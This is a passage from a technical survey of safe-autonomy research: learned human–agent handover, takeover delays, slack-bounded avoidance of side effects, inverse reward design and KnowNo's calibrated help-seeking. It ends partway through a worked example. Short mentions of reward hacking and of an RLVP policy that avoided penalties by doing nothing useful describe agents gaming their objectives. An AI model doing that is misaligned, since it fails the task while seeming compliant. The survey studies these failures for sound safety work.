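The method first looks for features that the agent should not have ignored. It fits a model that predicts the human's actions from everything the agent can perceive, and keeps the features that contribute to the predictions. It then goes through the kept features that the agent was ignoring and removes, one at a time, any that the model can do without and still predict as well. For example, if the human seems to rely on a camera's car detector, but the agent already measures the distance to the car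 with another sensor, the detector is removed as redundant. The positions of ambulances stay in, because no other feature explains why the human changes lanes near them.

The system then labels states in two ways:

- **Simulator states.** The agent counts as safe, because it has learned to act well there. The system predicts what the human would have done, and if the agent's value estimates rate that action much lower than its own, the state becomes a blind spot for the human.
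- **Demonstrated states.** If the agent and the human would act differently and one of the newly found features is present, such as an ambulance in the next lane, the state becomes a blind spot for the agent. If none is present, the system assumes that the human made a random error and gives the blind-spot label to the human.

There are far more simulator states than demonstrations, so the raw data would make the human look much worse than the agent. To correct this, the system estimates how common each kind of blind spot is in the real world. Write α_a for the share of real states that are blind spots for the agent, α_h for the human's share and α_n for the share where both can act. The system then solves three equations:

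- share of simulator states labelled as human blind spots = α_h / (α_h + α_n)
- share of demonstrated states labelled as agent blind spots = α_a / (α_a + α_n)
- α_a + α_h + α_n = 1

If the two labelled shares are 20% and 50%, then α_h is a quarter of α_n, and α_a equals α_n. Both the human and the agent can therefore act in four ninths of real states, only the human can in another four ninths, and only the agent can in the remaining ninth. The system resamples its data to match these proportions, then trains one random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) for the human and another for the agent.

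The third equation holds only if no state is a blind spot for both the human and the agent. Ramakrishnan and colleagues exclude shared blind spots, although these matter a great deal for the handover rule.

### The learned handover against either driver alone

The researchers compared the learned handover with the agent alone, the human alone and what they call the optimal handover. For the optimal handover, they trained another agent in the real version of each task to choose at each step whether the first agent or the human should act. This agent learned from real rewards, which the learned handover never received.

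The Catcher experiments varied how many of the blind spots belonged to the agent while keeping the total constant. The learned handover earned almost as much reward as the optimal one throughout, and much more than the agent or the human alone. It also left the agent in control more of the time than the optimal handover did. The results in the driving task were similar.

This is good evidence that the labels work when the human and the agent have different weaknesses. But transfers carried no penalty and the human was ready at every step, so the reward measures only how well the system chose between two drivers. It doesn't measure how useful that choice would be if the human had to be interrupted.

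On the highway, reward fell as the agent's blind spots became more common, even with optimal handover. When too many ambulances surround the car, the human and the agent may both have no safe action left. Even completely accurate predictions can be useless in such a state, because the system should have acted earlier.

### When every red tree looked like a danger

The clearest case of excessive deference involved the trees beside the highway. Their colour didn't matter for driving, but they were green in the simulator and red in both the demonstrations and the real version. Ramakrishnan and colleagues ran the system with and without its feature selection. Without it, the system always gave the human control.

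Every simulator state had green trees and counted as safe for the agent. All the agent's blind-spot labels came from demonstrations, where the trees were red. A predictor that could use tree colour therefore learned to associate red trees with danger, and the real highway had red trees everywhere.

The system then performed only as well as the human alone. It took all of the human's attention and left the human to drive past the trucks, which the agent would have handled better. A detector that flags any unfamiliar situation would have the same weakness, because a state with red trees differs from anything in the simulator.

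Feature selection solved the problem by dropping tree colour, which did not help to predict what the human did. The method needs enough demonstrations, and the learned handover matched the optimal one in both tasks only as the researchers supplied more of them. It also relies on the demonstrator's habits. If a driver always moved over beside one harmless billboard, the system could keep the billboard as a feature that predicts danger.

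### Random errors by the human

The human in these comparisons failed only in blind spots. Real people also make mistakes in situations they normally handle well, so Ramakrishnan and colleagues added random errors to the human's driving. The reward fell as the errors became more frequent, but the learned handover handled them better than the alternatives because it gave the agent more control wherever both could act.

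It even beat the "optimal" handover policy, which was trained with a human who made no random errors. That policy kept handing control to a driver who was now less reliable than the one it was trained with. The same could happen to a system tuned on alert test drivers and then used with tired ones.

The learned handover is robust in this way because it treats unexplained disagreements as human errors. Suppose the human makes random driving errors in 20% of the states where the agent would be right. A predictor that ignored these errors would rate the two as equally capable and share control between them. The system instead learns to favor the agent.

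But that assumption is dangerous if the agent has no feature for the hazard, as with the copper pipes in FlappyBird. When a human correctly avoids something the agent can't detect, the system would label the disagreement as a human error and become more likely to leave the agent in control there. The method therefore works better the more closely the available features track the hazard. Ramakrishnan and colleagues say that if a feature detects 30% of ambulances, the system can learn to hand over control for those. In demonstrations with the other 70%, it would tend to label the disagreement as human error.

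### What the comparison of p_a and p_h leaves out

The rule compares the two drivers but does not check whether either is good enough. If p_a is 0.60 and p_h is 0.65, the agent keeps control, although either would probably fail. The human also has to take over when p_a is 0.02 and p_h is 0.01, which lowers the chance of an error by only one percentage point.

The table below adds a third case and applies penalties to all three. The penalty is 100 for an error, 3 for a handover and 20 for a safe stop. The safe-stop penalty includes the risks of stopping. All figures are illustrative.

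| p_a | p_h | Agent | Human | Stop | Choice by the rule | Lowest expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.65 | 60 | 68 | 20 | Agent | Stop |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 2 | 4 | 20 | Human | Agent |
| 0.30 | 0.05 | 30 | 8 | 20 | Human | Human |

With these penalties, handing control to the human is worthwhile only if p_a exceeds p_h by more than 3/100, or 0.03. The difference is too small in the second case. In the first case, the system needs a third option, which the study does not include.

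The first case also contradicts the study's assumption that the two sides never share a blind spot. Under that assumption, the two probabilities could add up to at most 1. Here they add up to 1.25, so if both are accurate, there is at least a 25% chance that the state is a blind spot for both. The random forests are trained separately, so they can produce such a pair. A designer could treat a p_a + p_h above 1 as a simple warning and have the system slow down or stop instead of choosing a driver.

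Small differences between the two numbers are also hard to trust. The researchers tuned each classifier for its F1 score, which does not ensure that outputs of 0.02 from one and 0.01 from the other reflect a real difference of one percentage point. Because the system repeats the comparison at every step, small fluctuations could pass control back and forth several times a second. Ramakrishnan and colleagues mention two other possible rules, preferring the agent whenever it can act or keeping the number of handovers low. Either would reduce this problem, but they tested only the simple comparison.

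### Planning for a driver who may not respond

The rule also assumes that the human takes over instantly. *Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein, 2016) presents an earlier model in which a handover takes time and can fail. The car in this model can drive itself only on some roads, such as well-mapped ones, and needs the driver on the rest.

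In this model, a state includes both where the car is and who is driving. An action includes both a direction to take and who should drive next. If the system wants to change drivers, the current one keeps driving while the request is pending, and the outcome has the probability

P(next location and next driver) = T(next location, given the current driver's action) × ρ(next driver, given the request).

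T describes how the car moves, and ρ is the probability that a particular driver is in control after the request. The rule based on p_a and p_h amounts to setting ρ to 1 for whichever driver the system chooses.

To estimate ρ, Wray and colleagues model the request as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a method for planning a series of actions when the agent can't directly observe everything that matters. Here, the car can't observe whether the driver is paying attention. It tracks how much time is left, which message it sent last and what state the driver seems to be in, based on noisy cabin sensors. At each moment it can send another message or abort the handover and pull over. It can make the messages increasingly insistent, but the model also accounts for how much they annoy the driver.

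The car solves this smaller problem in advance for various situations and passes the resulting values of ρ to its route planner. In an invented example, the direct route takes 10 minutes but needs a handover, while a route the car can drive alone takes 12. If the driver doesn't respond, the car pulls over and loses 15 minutes. The direct route then takes 10 + 15 × (1 − ρ) minutes on average. At ρ = 0.8 that is 13 minutes, so the longer route is better. The direct route is faster on average only if the driver responds more than about 87% of the time. An unreliable handover should therefore influence the choice of route long before the car needs the driver.

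Wray and colleagues also define when such a plan is safe. A state is live if whoever is in control can drive there, and a plan is strong if it guarantees that the car stays in live states. A plan that might take a self-driving car onto an unmapped road while the driver is distracted is weak, no matter how short its average trip is.

Wray and colleagues tested the approach on road maps of ten cities from OpenStreetMap, a public map database, and reported that collaboration between driver and car was beneficial. Wray's doctoral thesis, *Abstractions in Reasoning for Long-Term Autonomy* (2019), compares the driver alone, the car alone and the two together on whether the trip reaches its goal, how much of it the car drives itself and how long it takes. These measure the right trade-off, because a car that can use only some roads may be unable to finish a trip alone. But the drivers in the test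 were modelled, so it can't establish how often real people would respond.

The safety guarantee also assumes that the car can always abort safely by pulling over, which may be impossible in a tunnel or on a narrow bridge, and that the car is told in advance who can drive where. In the driving model, the human can drive everywhere. Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out that their own system instead has to learn where each side fails. Their approach ignores the time a handover takes, which the driving model plans for, so the two approaches complement each other. A car that has no information about its driver's abilities also has to learn when to take control back.

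Another model in Wray's thesis lets the driver's condition change during the trip. At each intersection, an attentive driver has a 10% chance of becoming tired and then stays tired. After seven intersections, the chance that the driver is still attentive is 0.9^7, or 48%. In the 2019 handover study, by contrast, p_h depends on the traffic and the road but not on how long the person has been driving.

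The car in this model can observe tiredness only through a sensor that is right 75% of the time. If the probability that the driver is tired starts at 10%, one report of tiredness raises it only to 25%, because most such reports are false alarms. So a car that kept control after a single report would usually be wrong about the driver. The model assumes that every handover succeeds, so it accounts for the driver's fitness but not for the handover delay.

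### How long drivers take to take over

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of that delay, with 4,556 participants. Takeover time ran from a request, or a critical event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button.

The average over 520 experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for single conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 108 km/h, a car travels about 82 metres in 2.72 seconds. The longest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so it partly reflects how long they chose to take.

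The next table gives the differences that Zhang and colleagues found when the same study compared two conditions.

| Change in conditions | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Large instead of small time budget | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert without another task | +1.19 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound instead of a purely visual request | −1.41 s |

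The figures for closed eyes and for sound come from only a few studies. The averages are also hard to apply to real driving, because most of the studies tested the same people more than once and people get faster with practice. A driver whose car asks for help once a year would be closer to the slower first attempt.

Drivers also took over more slowly when they had more time, averaging 3.95 seconds in situations with little urgency and 2.25 seconds in urgent ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that drivers with time to spare use it to check the mirrors and adjust their position. A short takeover time is therefore not always a good sign, and some of the studies found that quick responses came with dangerously hard braking or steering.

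The averages probably make handovers look safer than they are. Drivers who never responded had no takeover time, so the averages exclude them. Nearly all the experiments took place in simulators, where a collision harms nobody. Crashes also depend more on the slowest drivers than on the average driver, and Zhang and colleagues warn against deriving a safe time budget from their results. According to one earlier review they cite, less than 7 seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver, and according to another, 10 seconds is adequate.

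### Why a late handover can be worse than stopping

Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second detects a blocked lane 100 metres ahead, and its software has low confidence in any route round it. If the car brakes immediately at 6 metres per second squared, a firm stop on a dry road, it needs 30² / (2 × 6) = 75 metres and stops 25 metres before the blockage.

If the car keeps its speed and asks the driver to take over, an average driver responds after about 82 metres, leaving only 18. Even if the driver brakes just as hard, the car reaches the obstacle at about 26 metres per second, or 94 km/h. The driver may be far better than the car at handling blocked lanes, but by the time they respond, the car is too close to the obstacle for that skill to help.

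With a warning 300 metres ahead, the driver could take up to 7.5 seconds to respond and still stop in time. The probabilities p_a and p_h might be the same in both cases, but the chance that the driver takes control in time differs, and comparing p_a with p_h doesn't account for that.

This chance, q, can be added to the expected loss. In the third row of the earlier table, p_a was 0.30, p_h was 0.05 and a handover had an expected loss of 8, against 20 for stopping. If the driver responds too late, the agent is still driving and its own risk applies. The expected loss of a handover is then

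3 + q × 5 + (1 − q) × 30.

At q = 0.5 this is 20.5, so stopping becomes slightly better. A driver who takes over in a rush may also drive worse than one who has been driving all along. The 2019 study learned p_h from demonstrations in which the human was already in control, so its estimate doesn't account for someone who looks up from a phone and grabs the wheel. If the rush raises p_h to 0.25, a handover has an expected loss of 29 even when 80% of drivers respond in time.

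Stopping can also be dangerous. A car that stops suddenly may be hit from behind, and one that stops in its lane may block the ambulance it should have made way for. The figure of 20 would be too low in fast, dense traffic and too high beside an empty hard shoulder. The car can start to slow down while it calls the driver, which gives the driver more time to respond and makes any collision less severe. Remote staff who answer questions can be slow too, but a car that has already stopped can wait for them.

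A predictor for handovers therefore has to look further ahead than one for queries to an oracle that answers immediately. In the 2019 experiments, the system calculated p_a from the current state, so the warning could arrive at the same time as the danger. In the query experiments, Ramakrishnan and colleagues had used a transition model to predict a few steps ahead. A car that makes ten decisions a second would have to predict 100 steps ahead to give 10 seconds' warning, and the movements of other traffic become very uncertain over that time.

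Some blind spots stay in one place, such as a confusing junction or a stretch of roadworks. The car can find these on a map and alert the driver minutes in advance. But an ambulance can turn out of a side street without warning. Zhang and colleagues recommend longer-range sensors and communication between vehicles, and an ambulance that announced its approach by radio could give the driver time to prepare. Without that notice, the car has to start slowing down by itself before the driver can take over.

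## Planning a route that avoids risky states

A car that can predict where it tends to fail can plan a route that avoids those places. The trip is longer, but the car doesn't have to interrupt anyone for help. To plan this way, it needs an estimate of which states to avoid and a limit on how long a detour it may take.

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, learn the estimate from feedback and set the limit explicitly. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that works out, without feedback on its behaviour, which situations its designer never considered, and avoids them.

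### A limit on the detour

Saisubramanian and colleagues study agents whose model of the world is good enough for the task but omits some of the damage they do along the way. In their later journal paper, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022), a robot has to push a box across a room as fast as possible. Its model covers everything that affects the time but nothing about the rug, so the robot pushes the box straight over the rug and dirties it. The researchers call an unwanted effect that the model omits a negative side effect.

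The agent collects feedback on its actions and trains a random forest to predict a penalty for each combination of state and action. This model estimates the size of the harm rather than a probability, which is what a blind-spot predictor returns. If one perceived state matches several real ones, the researchers suggest using the expected penalty. For example, if an ambulance is present on 2% of visits and the penalty is 100 when it is there, the expected penalty would be 2.

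The agent then plans again with the learned penalties. In terms of costs, it solves this problem:

choose the policy π that minimises H(π), subject to C(π) ≤ C* + δ.

C(π) is the expected cost of the task under the policy, such as the travel time, and C* is the lowest possible cost. H(π) is the expected total penalty for side effects. The slack, δ, is how far C(π) may exceed C*. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a traveller who accepts arriving up to 20% later than on the fastest route.

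Because the task comes first and side effects second, nobody has to decide how many extra minutes a clean rug is worth. The slack also guarantees a minimum level of performance on the main task. A weighted sum of the two objectives would require that decision and wouldn't provide that guarantee.

### Three routes

Suppose an agent can take a route that costs 10 and crosses three flagged cells, one that costs 13 and crosses one, or one that costs 16 and crosses none. The flagged cells are equally harmful. The table shows the agent's choice at three levels of slack.

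| Slack | Highest cost allowed | Cost of chosen route | Flagged cells crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| 4 | 14 | 13 | 1 |
| 6 | 16 | 16 | 0 |

A slack of 2 changes nothing because no other route fits within it. The first 3 units of slack let the agent avoid two flagged cells, and the next 3 let it avoid only one more. With a slack of 6, the agent uses all 6 units without checking whether the last 3 are worthwhile. Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their method, which uses all the slack it needs to reduce harm even when the last part of the detour makes little difference.

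An agent that minimizes a weighted sum adds a penalty of w to a route's length for each flagged cell, so the three routes total 10 + 3w, 13 + w and 16. It takes the direct route when w is below 1.5, the middle one when w is between 1.5 and 3, and the long one when w is above 3. In contrast, w has no effect on the agents with a fixed slack. Even if w ranges from 0.1 to 100, the agent with a slack of 2 crosses all three flagged cells and the agent with a slack of 6 takes the long route.

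Slack is therefore a poor safeguard against a collision with an ambulance. The researchers propose it only for harm that is undesirable but isn't safety-critical and doesn't prevent the agent from finishing its task.

The agent can calculate how much slack it would need to avoid all harm. It plans once with every action available, then removes the actions that cause side effects and plans again. The difference in expected cost between the two plans is the minimum slack needed, which is 16 − 10 = 6 in the example. If no plan remains, the algorithm returns infinity. The calculation is exact only if the penalty model identifies every harmful action and the planner finds the best plan both times.

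To keep within the limit, the planner restricts the choice of actions in each state. An action remains available if it worsens the expected result of the task by no more than

η = (1 − γ)δ

compared with the best action there. The discount factor γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later costs count for less. Even an agent that lost η at every step would have a total discounted loss of only η/(1 − γ) = δ, so the limit always holds.

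But the rule is strict about detours in which a single decision accounts for the whole loss. With γ = 0.95, the value in the tests, a slack of 4 gives an η of 0.2. An agent at a fork could then not leave the direct route for one that is 3 worse, although the table allows it, because the slack in the table applies to the whole trip. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* cites earlier work that ignored these bounds, which gives up the guarantee but can still be useful in practice.

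### Boxes and puddles

The journal paper tests the method on two tasks, each with five maps of 15 by 15 cells. In the first task, the agent pushes a box to a goal, and every action takes one unit of time. Pushing the box over one type of surface carries a penalty of 10, and pushing it over another type carries a penalty of 5.

In the driving task, a car crosses each cell at low speed for a cost of 2 or at high speed for a cost of 1. Driving fast through a puddle splashes water, with a penalty of 10 if a pedestrian is nearby and 5 otherwise. The car can avoid all harm by slowing down, without changing its route.

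Corrections were the most efficient form of feedback, as they were in FlappyBird. With 500 randomly chosen actions, exact penalties or strict approval from the overseer also reduced harm considerably. Demonstrations were better than no feedback, but even larger numbers of them didn't always reduce harm to the minimum. They contained too few examples of harm, and sometimes the demonstrated action would have exceeded the agent's slack, so the agent couldn't adopt it.

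The penalty model in the driving task is easy to learn because it uses only the speed, the presence of a puddle and the presence of a pedestrian, which gives eight combinations. A few hundred labels can cover them many times, but the same number would cover little of the variation in camera images.

To test the effect of slack, Saisubramanian and colleagues calculated the amount needed to avoid all harm and gave the agent between 40% and 100% of it. As the slack increased, the average penalty tended to fall, while the average cost of the task rose only slightly. Avoiding all harm usually required slack of no more than 15% of the task's expected cost, which would be three extra minutes on a 20-minute trip.

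The tests show that the planner can find short detours where they exist, which is encouraging for places with good alternatives. How many exist depends on the map. In the three-route example, avoiding all harm makes the trip 60% longer, and in a town with a single bridge the detour could be longer still.

*Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, 2021) describes a survey about a robot vacuum cleaner that sprays the walls and a self-driving car that gives a bumpy ride. Each scenario received 183 valid responses, and people were generally willing to accept somewhat worse performance, such as a longer route, in return for fewer side effects. They were more willing with the car, perhaps because human drivers also take detours to avoid bad roads. But the trips were hypothetical, and someone who accepts a longer route in principle may still object to ten extra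 minutes on the way to work.

The method also needs features that show where the harm occurs. In another test, the researchers removed the puddles and pedestrians from what the driving agent could perceive, and it became worse at avoiding harm. An agent that perceives only its speed can learn that driving fast is sometimes harmful, but not where it is harmful.

Suppose a trip crosses 40 cells, four of them with puddles, and the slack allows the car to drive slowly through four cells. A car that can detect the puddles slows down at those four and avoids splashing anyone. Without that ability, it would pick four cells arbitrarily and slow down for only 0.4 puddles on average. To be sure of slowing down at every puddle, it would have to drive slowly the whole way, and the trip would take twice as long.

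Other agents can also make a state risky. *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to harm that arises when several agents interact. In two test domains, agents that coordinated their plans within a slack avoided this harm better than agents that planned separately.

### What the designer could have meant

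Feedback reveals a side effect only after someone has objected to it or the agent has caused it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted a robot to avoid a danger that no one had mentioned. In their test world, Lavaland, a robot crosses a grid to reach a target. Its designer expects only dirt and grass, and writes a reward that favours short routes and keeps the robot off the grass. If the robot then encounters lava and takes the reward literally, it may drive straight through, because the reward does not penalise lava.

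Inverse reward design treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the worlds they had in mind. The written reward, or proxy, is a set of weights w̃ on features such as "grass" and "target". The robot considers many other sets of weights, w, and estimates how likely each is to be the true one:

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

M̃ is the training world, and P(w) is the probability of w before the robot takes the proxy into account. φ̃ lists how much of each feature the robot would collect on average in the training world if it followed the proxy, so w·φ̃ is the score of that behaviour under w. A higher β means more confidence in the designer's skill. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for all the proxies the designer could have written, so that w doesn't become more probable just because it gives every behaviour a high score.

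If w strongly favours grass, the proxy produces bad behaviour according to w, and a competent designer would probably have written a different proxy, so w becomes less likely. The weight on lava has no such effect. The training world contains no lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero, as it would be under any other proxy, and the lava weight drops out of both exp(β w·φ̃) and Z(w).

If the robot starts out thinking that lava is equally likely to have a weight of −10, 0 or +10, it still thinks so after considering the reward. It has learned that the designer prefers dirt to grass and that the reward gives no reliable information about lava.

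Calculating Z(w) exactly would mean solving a planning problem for every possible proxy, so the paper uses two approximations. One samples a limited number of proxies. The other treats the proxy's behaviour in the training world as an expert demonstration and applies an existing method for learning rewards from demonstrations.

### Planning for the bad cases

The estimate alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava. The average of −10, 0 and +10 is 0, so a robot that maximises its average expected reward treats lava as neutral ground and crosses it whenever that is quicker. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of possible weights, w_1, w_2 and so on, and choose the route ξ that maximises

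Σ_t min_i w_i·φ(s_t).

The robot scores each state s_t on a route using the lowest value it has under any of the sampled rewards. A lava cell therefore scores −10, and the robot goes around it unless the detour scores even lower.

The researchers also tried applying one worst-case reward to the whole route, but this was substantially less reliable, probably because a single sampled reward has to be pessimistic about every kind of unfamiliar terrain at once. For example, if ice is also new, one of two sampled rewards might give lava −10 and ice +10, and the other the reverse. A route across one cell of each scores 0 under both rewards, so it looks harmless. Taking the minimum at each step gives the same route −20.

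Any worst-case rule also needs a reference point, because shifting all the features by a constant can change which route is best in the worst case, though not which is best on average. Setting the reference to the average features of the training world worked best. The researchers attributed this to the similarity between the training and test worlds, since a route like those in training was usually available. Another option is to set the features of the starting state to zero, which tends to make a very uncertain robot stay where it is.

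### The Lavaland results

The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The researchers compared the share of runs in which the robot entered lava for robots that used the inference and for one that followed the proxy literally.

In the simplest version, the robot had a feature for lava, but the designer had never had a reason to set its weight. In another, the robot had two sensors that agreed in training, but one read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. With the inference, the robot entered lava far less often in the first version and deceptive cells far less often in the second. When the sensors disagreed, the robot went to the target that both identified.

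A harder version had no lava feature. Each cell produced 50 numbers whose distribution depended on the terrain. In one condition, the designer fitted a reward directly to these numbers from 1,000 examples of familiar terrain, and the robot avoided lava about as well as in the simple version. In the other, a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, and all the methods did much worse. The robot that followed the proxy literally did badly because the classifier had a fair chance of labelling at least one lava cell as the target. The inference was difficult because it had to find a linear reward that matched behaviour planned on the classifier's labels, which are a non-linear function of the 50 numbers, and also work out how uncertain that reward was.

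Inverse reward design detects combinations of features that the designer never encountered. It does not flag an ambulance that looks exactly like the white cars in the simulator, but a predictor trained on real-world feedback can.

The measure of success, the share of runs that entered lava, also favours caution. A robot that never left its starting cell would have scored perfectly. The measure doesn't show how much longer the safe routes were or how many robots reached the target. Lava was also the only new terrain, so avoiding everything unfamiliar was always right.

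### A giant pot of gold

Outside Lavaland, most new things are harmless and some are valuable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold just as it avoids lava. The designer's reward provides no information about either, so the robot judges both by the lowest weight it sampled. On the highway with red trees, a worst-case planner whose reward could depend on tree colour would have found no acceptable road.

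The robot's caution may also depend on how many possible rewards it samples. Suppose only one possible reward in a hundred rates a new surface as disastrous. The robot has about a 10% chance of drawing such a reward with ten samples, and over 99% with 500. Taking more samples gives a better picture of the possible rewards, but it also makes the robot more likely to act on the most extreme one.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a rule that depends less on a single sample. In its example, an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations on a small grid with one tile of unknown reward. The demonstrations fit crossing the tile and going round it equally well. If the agent plans with the average reward, crossing has a value of 8.0 and going round 5.2, so it crosses. If it subtracts two standard deviations from the average, the value of crossing drops to 2.7 and it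 goes round.

The number of standard deviations sets how cautious the agent is. If the value of crossing falls linearly as this number rises, and the value of the detour stays at 5.2, the agent switches to the detour at just over one standard deviation. The demonstrations can't determine the right number because they don't show whether the tile contains lava or gold. The choice depends on how bad a mistake would be and how much reward the agent would give up by taking a detour, as in the comparison of acting, asking and avoiding.

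Another way to reduce needless caution is to exclude far-fetched possibilities. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) prepares the agent only for bad rewards that still correlate with the designer's proxy reward to a specified degree. The designer has to choose that degree in advance. In complex environments, the designer also has to find features that capture what matters, because with arbitrary features the proxy may correlate little or not at all with the true reward. The method is therefore easiest to use when the designer already has a good idea of how wrong the reward might be.

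*RLVP* (2026) trained a policy with penalties for violations but no reward for completing the task. Success fell to zero in every run because the policy avoided all penalties by doing nothing useful. Reliably achieving both high success and few violations required restoring the task reward, giving credit for complying with the rules, and adding demonstrations of compliant behaviour. A small slack prevents this kind of collapse, but Saisubramanian and colleagues warn that an agent with a very large slack may fail to complete its task.

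An agent can find out whether a new thing is lava or gold by asking its designer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected such questions to be essential, and *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) adds them. According to a forum post on the method, the agent offers the designer a few possible rewards, and the designer picks the one that leads to the best behaviour. The agent then updates its estimates and asks again. The questions take some human attention, but one answer about gold can spare the agent a detour around every later pot of it.

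### When no clear route exists

If a car is already beside the ambulance, removing every harmful action may leave the car with no actions, in which case the slack algorithm returns infinity. The planner can still look for the least harmful way out if its penalties are larger for greater harm.

The worst-case rule in inverse reward design can fail badly if the reference point is poorly chosen. Suppose the robot starts on lava and uses its starting state as the reference point. Lava then has a value of 0 under every sampled reward, and dirt is valued relative to lava. Under the reward that gives lava +10, dirt looks about 10 points worse, so the robot prefers to stay on the lava. If the reference point is instead the average of the training features, dirt looks familiar and lava looks risky, so the robot leaves.

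Even if an agent starts somewhere safe, every route may cross a flagged region, as when a rug covers the whole floor. Saisubramanian and colleagues tested agents on box-pushing maps where harm was unavoidable, with the slack set at 15% of the task's expected cost. Most forms of feedback still helped the agent reduce the harm. Strict approval did less well because it rejects mild and severe side effects alike, and an agent that has to accept some harm needs to know how bad each option is.

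The researchers also suggest changing the environment. A person looks at the agent's planned route and chooses the change with the largest benefit, which is the reduction in the penalty minus the cost of the change. If every delivery dirties the rug at a penalty of 5 and moving the rug costs 20, moving it gives a net benefit from the fifth delivery onwards. This takes human effort once, whereas a query or handover takes it on every trip. It works in a warehouse or a living room, but a robotaxi company can't change the streets around a hospital.

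The agent can also ask whether some of the flagged effects are acceptable. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) have the agent ask only if it can't find a plan whose side effects it knows to be safe. Their algorithm tries to find a safe plan, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible. In their experiments, it chose nearly optimal questions and took much less computation than a method guaranteed to find the best ones.

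### When the model mispredicts the detour

All these planners rely on a transition model. Saisubramanian and colleagues add a penalty for side effects to the agent's model but leave its transitions unchanged. A short version of the work, *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020), assumes that the best way to do the task in the model is also the best way in the real world. This assumption is reasonable for the rug, which gets dirty without changing how the box moves, but it fails if the feature missing from the model also affects movement.

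The route with a cost of 16 crosses no flagged cells as planned, but the car could still slide into one. For example, ten of its moves might run alongside a flagged region on a wet road, with neither the simulator nor the agent's sensors capturing the wetness. If each of those moves has a one in ten chance of sliding the car into the region, the car enters it once per trip on average, and the chance of at least one slide is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. The route with a cost of 13 crosses one flagged cell. If the rest of that route is dry, both routes average one flagged cell per trip, so the agent has chosen a route with a cost 3 higher without lowering that average, even though it planned to enter none.

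Even with correct penalties, an agent can enter a dangerous cell if its model is wrong about which moves lead there. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* makes the same point about planning models learned from data, since a plan can have real-world side effects that an inaccurate model fails to predict. The slack also limits only the detour's cost in the model, so a closed road or a slow surface that the model misses can make the real cost much higher.

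More recent work extends caution to the transitions. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a planner that uses data to update a probability distribution over the model's unknown parameters, including those that govern movement. At each step, the planner evaluates the future with a risk measure, such as the average over the worst tenth of the possible parameter values. If the data are consistent with the car sliding on either 0% or 10% of moves, a cautious planner can prepare for 10% and keep the car an extra lane away from the danger. But it can only account for sliding if the model has a parameter for it.

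Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, treat uncertainty in a robot's predictions as a hazard. Their robot uses a world model, a neural network that learns to predict what its camera will show after an action. The system measures how uncertain these predictions are and uses data to set the threshold above which they count as unreliable. If an action could lead to a known danger or to a state where the predictions are unreliable, the system replaces it with a safer one.

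In simulation and on a real robot arm, Seo and colleagues found that the filter detected potentially unsafe situations early and reliably proposed safe actions. This improves on a planner that relies on its model everywhere, because the robot also avoids places where it can't tell whether the route is safe. But it may avoid harmless new objects for the same reason, and it may miss a hazard that looks familiar. If wet and dry roads look the same to the camera and the model was trained only on dry ones, it can predict with high confidence that the car will go straight on a wet road. The model would need data from real slides to become uncertain about that road.

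## A robot planner that asks with a calibrated error rate

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a planning system for robots that take instructions in everyday language. The designer chooses a failure rate, such as 15%, and KnowNo uses a statistical method called conformal prediction to work out when the robot has to ask a person. In Catcher and FlappyBird, a designer could not choose the failure rate in advance, because the researchers matched the agent's threshold to an estimated frequency of blind spots.

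### From an instruction to a list of options

Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to place the bowl in the microwave, and the counter holds a metal bowl and a plastic one. KnowNo gives a large language model the instruction and a list of the objects, and the model proposes four different next steps. KnowNo adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", shuffles the five and asks the model for the letter of the correct one. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, so KnowNo uses the probabilities of the letters A to E as the model's confidence in each option.

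Scoring whole sentences would work less well. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its parts, so a long sentence tends to score lower than a short one that is no better. In tasks with a vague position, the robot asked for help in 82% of cases when Ren and colleagues scored full sentences, and in 69% when they scored letters.

The letters' probabilities are unreliable because language models are often confidently wrong. Conformal prediction works even when they are inaccurate, because it uses examples with known answers to measure how low the probability of the correct option tends to fall, and sets the cut-off accordingly.

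### Nineteen examples and a cut-off

Suppose the designer accepts an error rate of 10% and has 19 calibration examples, which are tasks where a person has marked the correct option. The method then has four steps:

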